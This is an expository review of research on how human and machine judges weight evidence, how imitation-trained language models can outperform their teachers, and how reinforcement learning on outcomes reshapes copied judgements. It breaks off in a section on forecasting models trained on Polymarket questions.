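Algorithm aversion is the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm too quickly after seeing it make a mistake. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 field observations from a retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors from a system presented as AI than to errors from a traditional forecasting model, and adjusted its forecasts more when it performed badly. Both kinds of forecast came from a computer, so the managers were reacting partly to the label "AI".

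IESE Insight reports that most managers at the fashion retailer Zara were more likely to override a pricing tool's advice when they had too many recommendations to check. Clearer feedback on the revenue they achieved led the managers who overrode the tool most often to follow its advice more closely.

Some departures from a rule reflect different aims rather than mistakes in prediction. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores led judges to give longer felony sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges remained lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy.

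People can also follow a rule more readily than its information justifies. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. But fear of blame can't fully explain how judges respond to recommendations, because judges in the city Angelova studied released more than half of the people recommended for detention.

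## Experiments on models trained only to imitate people

Models that copied psychologists and the weaker bail judges did better than the people themselves, because the models applied each person's usual policy without the variation from case to case. A language model also learns by copying people, so copying alone might give it the same advantage.

But a language model learns the probability of each possible answer and normally draws one at random from that distribution, which brings the variation back. If 70 per cent of reviewers would fund a proposal and 30 per cent would reject it, a perfect imitator funds it 70 per cent of the time, so it reproduces the reviewers' noise as well as their policy.

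Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that such an imitator cannot do better than its best teacher. Suppose k experts are equally likely to answer any question x, and expert i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y|x). With unlimited data, the usual training method leads the model to the average of these probabilities:

f(y|x) = [f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)] / k

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the highest number in it.

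Developers can get round this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice is. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to one, and near zero it almost always gives the most probable answer. The table shows the effect of lowering the temperature in two invented chess positions. In the first, 40 per cent of players find the good move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones. In the second, 30 per cent find the good move, 50 per cent play the same bad move, and two other bad moves get 10 per cent each.

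| Temperature | Good move, scattered mistakes | Good move, shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote. It removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it makes mistakes more common when most people share them.

### Chess models that surpassed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three small language models to continue the written records of chess games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. The first model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models were never given a board or the rules, and their training did not reward winning. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal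 move in five attempts.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached roughly 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the best players it imitated. The gain for the model capped at 1000 is large, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent against them.

To see where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games played by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. These results fit the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players make different blunders.

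Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its teachers' moves varied less. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that players' choices in common positions did become more uniform as the rating cap rose. This explanation is plausible, but there were only three models, and the two successful ones finished at about the same level. Perhaps a model of this size cannot get much beyond 1500 without being shown the board. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

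*When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter *Programmable Mutter*, treats the result as an ensemble effect, like a crowd at a fair whose average guess of an ox's weight beats most individual guesses. Zhang and colleagues mostly agree, and say they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. "Transcendence" is therefore an inflated term for the effect Goldberg got by averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists, though the gain in chess was much bigger.

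In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers gave five simulated experts the correct weights for a classification task, with different random errors added for each expert. They then trained a linear model on 10,000 cases, each labelled by one of the five experts at random. When the experts' errors were large and the temperature was low, the model beat the best expert. Imitation can therefore correct wrong weights as well as careless slips, provided the experts' weights are wrong in different ways.

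### Specialists and combined knowledge

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists removing noise as one of five ways an imitator can surpass people. Another is specialisation, which works because people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse, so that each averages 60 per cent. If each writes four fifths of the text on their own subject, an imitator will be right 78 per cent of the time on both subjects, even at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. If each wrote four fifths of the text on the other's subject instead, the imitator would be right only 42 per cent of the time. Cunningham suggests that conspiracy theories may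 be a real example of this, since the people who write most about them may know least.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with language models that learned facts about fictional people and places from simulated experts. In the test of noise removal, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about as many as a single expert at a temperature of 1. The experiment's design favoured this result, because the experts' errors were random. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

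In the test of specialisation, each expert knew as little as 1 per cent of the facts but wrote about those more often than about the others. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Abreu and colleagues also asked the model questions that no single expert could answer. For instance, one expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's currency. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guesses based on simple patterns in the data. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right. So imitation can combine different people's knowledge, but less reliably than it removes their noise.

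Cunningham calls this third mechanism interpolation, and his example can be put in terms of weights. Suppose a proposal has three features, each of which adds its weight to the proposal's value if present and subtracts it if absent. The true weights are 5, 3 and 2. One expert has seen a proposal with all three features, worth 10, and one that lacked only the second, worth 4. Half the difference gives the second weight, 3. Another expert has seen a proposal with all three features and one that lacked only the third, worth 6, and can work out in the same way that the third weight is 2. A model trained on both experts' records can infer all three weights and calculate that a proposal with only the first feature is worth 0, which neither expert could work out from their own records.

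This works only if the experts wrote down what the proposals turned out to be worth. If they also wrote down guesses about every other possible proposal, Cunningham expects the model to learn roughly the average of their mistaken weights. The distinction matters for language models because their training text contains both reports of outcomes and people's predictions.

The other two mechanisms are more speculative. An imitator might make better assumptions than people do about what patterns to expect, and so find one that people had missed in their own observations. It might also use people's tacit knowledge in a new way. Many people can recognise a persuasive text but cannot write one. A computer that has learned to copy their ratings can search thousands of texts for the one they would rate highest, though the search also favours texts whose copied ratings are too high.

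An imitator can also do worse than its teachers. If people record only part of what they have seen, a model that reasons as they do will know less than they do. In a later, unfinished note, *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) suggests that language models have seen more cases than any person but generalise less well from them, which makes them good at common problems and bad at rare ones.

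### Mistakes that all the teachers share

Suppose reviewers rate drafts out of ten. They all rate a certain kind of draft too high by b, and each also makes an independent error of typical size s. The average squared error of the mean of n ratings is

b² + s²/n

With b = 1 and s = 2, one reviewer has an average squared error of 5. Averaging ten reviewers reduces this to 1.4, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 1.004, but adding more reviewers never brings it below 1.

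Judges can share the same wrong weights, or each can have their own. If some reviewers overrate clarity and others overrate ambition, their errors will roughly cancel in the mean, but if they all overrate clarity, a model that copies them will too. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, the gap between models of judges and the best weights includes both kinds of error, so a model that learned from many judges at once might close some of it.

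Using several language models as judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev Choice, a model built to return a verdict instead of text. In the 84 cases where Jev Choice was confidently wrong, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 to 97 per cent of their verdicts, and their median did so in at least 82 cases. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since four models agreeing against it is some evidence that it is wrong. But if the key is right, a panel of models offers almost no protection against such errors.

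Shared errors are also hard to detect. Cunningham points out that many benchmarks use human labels as the correct answers. If people consistently misjudge some kind of case, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit for a correct answer.

### Language models as judges of cases

In a fairer test, a language model predicts outcomes that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Most of the models in these studies had some general reinforcement learning, so they are not pure imitators, but no one had trained them on these outcomes.

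*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compared three small language models with a decision-tree method fitted to past loans. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. The fitted method scored 0.73 and the language models between 0.61 and 0.67. Averaging the fitted method with the best language model lowered its score to 0.70. Stronger models can do well on some tabular data. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o had a median AUC of 0.82, though results varied widely from task to task.

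Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, came closest to a lens model study. They gave five language models 20 facts about each loan applicant in a well-known German data set and asked whether each was a good or bad risk. They compared the regression weights for each model's answers with those for the bank's classifications. Their measure of match is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions. The figures below cover 600 applicants, half of them good risks. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

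| Judge | Match of weights | Called good | Accuracy | Good risks among those called good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 9% | 53.5% | 38 of 55 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.03 | 6% | 52.5% | 24 of 33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 38% | 48.8% | 109 of 225 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 68% | 48.3% | 199 of 408 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 51% | 44.2% | 134 of 303 |
| Logistic regression | – | – | 71.5% | – |

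Accuracy understates how well Claude and DeepSeek did. Both rejected almost everybody, but about 70 per cent of the applicants they accepted were good risks, so their main fault may have been a far too strict cutoff. The other three models did no better than chance, and GPT-5.4-nano did worse.

The models applied their weights consistently, but the weights were poor. A regression on the 20 facts predicted each model's decisions with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.94, whereas the same kind of regression predicted the bank's classifications with an AUC of only 0.78. Replacing the models with linear copies of themselves would therefore have gained very little. The measure of match probably exaggerates how poor the weights were, because different weights can give similar predictions when cues overlap, but the accuracy of three of the models suggests that the weights really were poor.

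The results were different for 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights. Of ten language models, six had weights that matched the court's at 0.59 or better, with the best reaching 0.84, and the other four were near or below zero. Models with better-matched weights also predicted the court's decisions more accurately. Weller and Barkett suggest that the models could learn the court's weights from published legal doctrine, whereas German banks in the 1990s relied partly on social judgements that the law has since rejected. This is consistent with imitation, since an imitator can copy good weights only if people have expressed them. However, GPT-5.4-mini, which had the best match, had also coded the 45 facts about each case, so it may have been better than the other models at interpreting that coding.

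Weller and Barkett also tried telling the models which facts mattered most, as psychologists had done with students. In the court cases, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's match by 0.68 and GPT-5.4-nano's by 0.91. In the lending cases, no model's match exceeded 0.21, and accuracy stayed near chance. The models gave more weight to the applicant's bank account and the length of the loan, but not to sex or foreign-worker status. The bank had used both, but anti-discrimination law now restricts their use, so some of the remaining mismatch may be desirable.

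The most recent models still do poorly on a much larger task. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to score 10,000 Visa transactions, of which 1,000 belonged to a rare class that Visa does not disclose. GPT-6 Astra gave this class an average score of 0.26 and the other transactions 0.09, the clearest separation of any model. Yet at the very low rate of false alarms that Visa allows, no frontier model caught any of the 1,000. On a larger test set, a standard decision-tree method fitted to past transactions caught 8 per cent of the rare class, and Visa's own model caught 37.5 per cent. A small language model that Dou and colleagues had fine-tuned on billions of labelled transactions caught 38.3 per cent.

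The frontier models' scores may still contain some information about fraud, even when the models catch none of it. If Visa allowed one false alarm per thousand ordinary transactions, only 9 of the 9,000 could score above the cutoff. GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different scores, so many transactions were tied. If ten ordinary transactions shared its highest score, any cutoff low enough to flag a fraud would also flag those ten and exceed the limit.

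Dou and colleagues also found a possible example of a copied weight. Their fine-tuned model treated larger payments as more likely to belong to the rare class, although the class was about equally common at every payment size in the training data. The best frontier models did the same. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model learned this association from ordinary text and kept it through billions of labelled examples. But the weight may be correct, because payment size could help predict the class among transactions that are otherwise alike, even if it doesn't on its own.

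### Rating the whole case or adding up its features

Einhorn's pathologists could code a biopsy well but could not combine their own ratings into a useful forecast. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, ran a similar test with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first version, the model classified cases directly. In the second, it proposed ten yes-or-no features and coded every case on them, and a logistic regression set the weights. In the third, the model revised its features over 15 rounds after seeing which training cases the regression got wrong.

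| Task | Direct answer | Regression on the model's features | Regression on revised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default on a home-equity loan | 50.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
| Emotion of an online comment, seven options | 38.7% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| Topic of a news story, four options | 89.7% | 82.7% | 81.3% |

The loan result closely resembles Einhorn's. The model's overall judgement was worthless, but a formula could predict fairly well from features that the same model had chosen and coded. A strict cutoff cannot explain this failure, because the model called safe borrowers risky (74 to 86 per cent of them) about as often as it called risky borrowers risky (80 to 84 per cent).

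Direct judgement was clearly better for news stories. People had assigned the topics, and a model that has read a lot of human writing should be good at guessing which topic people would choose. Ten yes-or-no features leave out much of that knowledge. Whether a borrower will default, by contrast, is a fact about the world, and few people who write about loans have compared hundreds of borrowers' records with how their loans turned out.

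The comparison is not quite fair, because Claude saw some labelled examples before it proposed the features but none before it judged cases directly. Asking it for a yes or no also discarded information that a score out of 100 might have kept. Each test used only 100 cases, repeated over three splits of the data, so the differences of two to four points for online comments mean little. Butler and colleagues did not try equal weights, which would have shown how much of the gain required fitting. The study used one small model and only one task that concerned a real outcome, so it is weak evidence that language models generally resemble Einhorn's pathologists.

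### Information that the answers leave out

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the lens model inside language models. With human judges, researchers can only infer from the judgements how a person used a cue. With a language model, they can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to check whether the model's internal activity contained information about the cue.

Laubrock studied six base models, trained only to continue text, and later versions trained to be assistants. The task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked them the wrong way round. For one set of chat messages, people in a separate experiment reached an AUC of 0.82, so human judges could pick up useful cues too.

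The further training made the answers worse on average. In the two models for which Laubrock had a version from each stage, this happened while the model was learning to imitate example dialogues. The same kind of training can also help. Several base models were poor at judging whether negated statements were true, even though probes could detect the truth almost perfectly. The later versions mostly judged these statements correctly.

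So a language model's stated judgement can be much less accurate than what the model has learned. Cunningham anticipated this with a hypothetical model that had detected a cycle in old astronomical records that astronomers had missed. The model might still answer a direct question about Venus as a human astronomer would, but use the cycle if asked to continue the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

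Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this indirect approach with Llama 2, an early open model, in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, each pair containing a genuine abstract and a version whose results GPT-4 had changed. They counted the version to which Llama 2 assigned the higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it which was genuine. Llama 2 was slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists. This is one of the better signs that learning to predict text can beat experts on real outcomes, though GPT-4's edits may have left traces in the wording that were unrelated to neuroscience.

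A regression that combined the neuroscientists' choices with Llama 2's, weighted by confidence, did better than either alone. Adding people improved every combination of models that the researchers tried, because people and models found different items difficult. The models resembled one another more than they resembled the neuroscientists.

### How steady the weights are

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites evidence that language models often label data more consistently than people do, and attributes this to more stable weights. The regressions on lending decisions support that view, at least when every case has the same format.

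*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) asked experts and language models to rate how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and to decide whether to grant them disability benefits. Both groups' decisions were inconsistent with their own ratings, because benefits did not become more common as rated functioning got worse. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, but these scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. The models may have learned the inconsistency from people, or the cases may have confused both groups.

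The wording of a case can also change how much weight a model gives each fact. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three versions of the Qwen language model judged 500 invented situations. A source's track record had little influence when it appeared only in the original story, but could become important when the researchers restated it just before the judgement. Arranging the facts like a table mattered less than explaining how the evidence should affect the answer. A model that compares grant proposals might therefore give an applicant's record more weight because one proposal repeats it in the last paragraph. Lowering the temperature would not correct this, since the model could make the same mistake every time it read that proposal.

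## Experiments on reinforcement learning after imitation

Sampling at a low temperature makes a copied judgement more consistent but does not change how much weight it gives each feature of a case. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning can change these weights because it scores the model's outputs instead of comparing them with what people did. The studies of human judges suggest that such training could work quickly. People usually notice the useful features but often weight them poorly, and a model that imitates people copies both the features and the weights. Correcting a few weights requires far fewer outcomes than discovering the features would. Training on outcomes should therefore soon improve the small judgements, such as rating a draft, that form part of larger tasks.

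This argument is an inference from the older evidence, not an established result. Cunningham comes closest to stating it. He describes training on human ratings as a way to use knowledge that people cannot put into words, and he connects models that copy people with the regressions that beat clinicians. But he attributes the regressions' success to better assumptions about what patterns to expect, and does not suggest that outcomes could be used to correct copied weights. He also notes that those regressions had fewer cues than cases. A language model takes in far more variables, so the claim that only a few weights need correcting is the weakest step in the argument.

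A small example shows how much there might be to gain. Suppose a proposal's success depends on two uncorrelated features, a clear aim with a true weight of 0.6 and a believable budget with a true weight of 0.4. Reviewers weight them 0.2 and 0.8, and a model copies the reviewers. With both features in standard scores, the copied prediction's correlation with the best one is

(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) / √[(0.6² + 0.4²) × (0.2² + 0.8²)] = 0.74

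The last column assumes that the best weights have a validity of 0.50.

| Weights | Aim | Budget | Correlation with best prediction | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from reviewers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Refitted to outcomes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Refitting the weights nearly doubles the variation that the rating explains, from 14 to 25 per cent. But these reviewers are worse than most judges, since median matching in the lens model studies was 0.91. Equal weights capture almost all of the gain without using any outcome data. By a rough calculation, a regression would need about a dozen scored proposals before its weights beat the copied ones on average, and about 80 before they beat equal weights.

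Those numbers apply when somebody scores each proposal the model rates. The model gets much less evidence when its rating is one step in a larger task. Suppose it writes four drafts, submits the one it rates highest and learns only whether that draft wins funding. If a fifth of all drafts would win funding, choosing with the copied weights raises the success rate to about 32 per cent, and with the best weights to about 36 per cent. Separating those two rates by two standard errors would take around 800 submissions with each set of weights. So a weight that takes little data to correct when each judgement has its own outcome can take a lot when the only feedback is the outcome of the whole task.

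### How a reward changes the model's answers

How far a reward can move a copied judgement depends partly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse training that maximises

average reward − β × drift

Drift is the average of log(q/p₀) over the trained model's answers, where p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and q is the trained model's. The number β sets the price of drifting. With a little algebra, the whole expression becomes a constant minus β times the drift of q from one particular distribution:

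q*(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since drift is never negative, the ideal result of training is q*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results.

The table applies this to a good answer with a reward of 1, when all other answers earn nothing.

| β | Good answer starts at 1 in 100 | Good answer starts at 1 in a million |
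|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

A rare answer becomes more likely than a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. For a ratio of 99 to 1 the logarithm is 4.6, so with a reward advantage of 1 the switch happens when β falls below about 0.22. Li and Liu note that such a switch can look like a sudden new ability even though the model already gave the answer some probability.

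In practice, training can't apply the formula to every possible answer. It samples some answers, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. In eight attempts at a problem, a model has an 8 per cent chance of producing the 1-in-100 answer, but less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the 1-in-a-million answer. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

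The formula also shows what happens to copied weights. Suppose the model's ratings of a given draft vary normally around the copied rating, with standard deviation s, and the reward is minus the squared difference between the rating and the outcome. Multiplying the two exponentials gives another normal distribution. Its average lies part of the way from the copied rating to the true expected outcome, and the fraction of the way is

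2s² / (2s² + β)

This fraction is the same for every draft, so the weights themselves move in a straight line from the copied values to the true ones. For the two features above, with s = 1:

| β | Fraction of the way | Weights (aim, budget) | Correlation with best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.98 |
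| Near 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 1.00 |

Because of the flat maximum, moving the weights halfway recovers about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy, so even a fairly strict penalty need not do much harm. A model whose ratings vary very little is harder to correct, because it hardly ever produces a different rating that the reward could reinforce. If s is 0.1 instead of 1, a β of 2 lets the weights move only 1 per cent of the way. These figures assume unlimited outcomes and a model that can adjust its rating of every draft, which real training only approximates.

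### When checking is easier than producing

Many developers train models in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The main model then produces new answers, and the reward model scores them. A simpler method skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answers in the original pairs more probable.

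It is odd that training a reward model first should help, because it adds no new human opinions. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions this two-stage method gives the same result as training directly on the preferences, provided that the reward model and the main model can represent exactly the same set of preferences. They then compared the methods on a summarising task with small Pythia language models, using the same human preferences, starting model and optimiser for both. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst. GPT-4o judged the final summaries. The two-stage version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed in that range when the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

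Several explanations did not fit the results. A second pass of direct training failed to close the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped. Swamy and colleagues think the best remaining explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. They give the example of a maze, where a learner can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it must know which way to turn at every junction. The rule for recognising a good route is simpler, so it takes fewer examples to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only among ways of writing that would satisfy such a simple rule.

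They tested this by removing the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. When the summaries were only two words long, and so hardly harder to write than to judge, the two-stage method gained about 1 point. When the score was ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in order with one reference summary, it gained nothing. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Short summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve, but this can't explain the ROUGE-L result, because further direct training still raised that score slightly.

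The experiments suggest that models can learn a simple standard from relatively little data, which supports one step of the argument about weights. They do not show that training corrects the standard. The reward model learned from human preferences, so it is a flexible form of judgemental bootstrapping, and GPT-4o's ratings of the summaries do not measure a real-world outcome. If the reward model has learned from people to overrate believable budgets, the main model will learn to write proposals with believable budgets.

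Cunningham describes an earlier experiment by Stiennon and others, who trained a model to write summaries using human ratings. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that a model can write better than people by people's own standards of judgement. Cunningham cautions that the human writers, unlike the model, had no explicit incentive to satisfy the raters' criteria.

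### Does training add anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. They tested models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

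The trained models solved more problems than their starting models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved in 256 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard school mathematics problems and found that the starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

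Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting models could already produce the trained models' solutions. Part of their evidence is that the starting models assigned fairly high probability to those solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. In their tests, copying a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not.

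In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained their models from scratch, so they knew all of the training text and could follow the process more closely. The text included three collections of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format, two in different styles of code and one in ordinary prose. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, a 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to one of the code formats, called TinyGSM, within one pass through the problems. Most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time.

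Training usually settled on the format in which the model was most accurate, even if the model had seldom used it. One model began with 28 per cent of its answers in TinyGSM's format and 62 per cent in the other code format, and still ended up using TinyGSM's. But when the original text contained twice as much of the other code format, training settled on that format instead, although TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and the final model did worse. Reinforcement learning therefore usually strengthens the better of two copied habits, but it can strengthen the worse one instead.

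Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger drift penalty kept some variety and preserved the share of problems solved in 64 attempts, but Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak penalty lowered the share solved in 128 attempts. The two studies used different models and settings, so neither result is a safe guide to other systems.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests used problems too close to what the models could already do. The researchers first taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by putting brackets round each letter or removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names, and the model saw their definitions only in this first stage. In a second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for correctly applying two functions in a row. They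 then tested it on combinations of functions that the second stage had left out.

Reinforcement learning on only pairs of functions raised the model's accuracy on three functions in a row from about 5 to 30 per cent, and on four from 1 to 15 per cent. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the same problems gave an accuracy of only 15 per cent on pairs, compared with 64 per cent for reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6 per cent on three functions. Rewarding the model for single functions did not teach it to combine them either.

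On five functions in a row, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The skill of combining functions also carried over to an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must reach a target from given numbers. Accuracy was 17 per cent for a model with only the basic arithmetic skills and 35 per cent for one that had also learned to combine string functions.

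Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar effect with questions about invented people. To answer, a model had to combine facts it had memorised with facts in a text it was given. A model trained directly on worked examples of such questions scored 90 per cent on familiar kinds of question, but 18 per cent when a question involved a relation (such as "adviser of") that no training question had used. Reinforcement learning barely improved this model. Another model first learned to recall facts and to read them from the text as separate skills. At first it scored only 35 per cent on familiar kinds of question, but reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions nearly doubled its scores at all levels of novelty. It still outperformed its earlier version when both were allowed 512 attempts at each question.

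Cheng and colleagues also found that once the model had both skills, 50 combined examples were enough for a significant improvement. With fewer than a tenth of the available examples, its average score matched that of a model trained directly on all 180,919. This is the best support here for the idea that training can rearrange parts a model already has with little data, although combining two skills is a different kind of change from altering the weight of a cue.

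*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports experiments with three small language models. Some versions could carry out every individual step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that earned a reward. After they were given a modest number of worked examples of combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. Qu suggests that before training, developers measure how often the model produces a full solution and how well it performs each step alone. If both are high, training mainly amplifies what the model can already do. If only the steps are reliable, the model has to learn to combine them, and if neither is, it first needs to acquire the missing skills.

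This explains most of the apparent conflict. Yue and colleagues studied models that could already solve most of the problems given many attempts, whereas Yuan and colleagues built problems that their model almost never solved. Li and Liu point out that a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so any change can count as reweighting in the mathematical sense. They propose asking instead whether the model could have produced the behaviour in a realistic number of attempts. The formula for q* also applies only to questions that the training rewards, so it does not predict how a model will treat new questions, which the tests with unfamiliar combinations measured.

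Counting successes over many attempts is uninformative for a step such as rating a draft. A model that gives the right yes-or-no answer 60 per cent of the time will give it at least once in eight attempts on 99.9 per cent of cases, but it is still not a good judge. The correct rating is always among the model's possible answers, so even if reinforcement learning can only amplify answers the model can already give, it could still repair a judgement, though the model would have to learn which rating to favour in each case.

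The experiments on combining skills suggest that rewarding a model for a whole task may improve how it organises the steps before it improves the steps themselves. After training, Yuan and colleagues' model no longer ignored part of the problem, and its main kind of error became misapplying a single function. In Cheng and colleagues' successful model, 70 per cent of the remaining errors came from recalling memorised facts, up from 14 per cent before training. The models had not necessarily got worse at individual steps, since a model that ignores half of a problem has fewer chances to reveal errors in the rest.

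Models can also be trained on outcomes without reinforcement learning. Karan and colleagues rewrote expert solutions in small steps, keeping their content but bringing them closer to what the model itself would write. Ordinary imitation of these rewritten solutions rivalled reinforcement learning and often generalised better. When a developer has records of past cases with outcomes, fitting the model to them directly is simpler still and closer to what Goldberg and Dawes did with regression.

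### Forecasting models trained on real outcomes

Forecasting comes closest to testing the argument with real judgements. The model must decide how much weight to give to news, precedent and expert opinion, and the world eventually supplies an answer that nobody's taste can influence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), for example, describes a training environment built from resolved questions on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model may search for information from before a cutoff date 7 to 90 days ahead of the answer. It then states a probability p, and its reward is

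1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The squared difference, which Recht's derivation also used as a penalty, is called the Brier score, and lower is better. The designers hid the market's price, because a model that could see it might simply learn to copy the crowd. They also left out questions on which the price was already below 10 or above 90 per cent.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results on 1,265 Polymarket questions. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

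| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training on outcomes | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Best model trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

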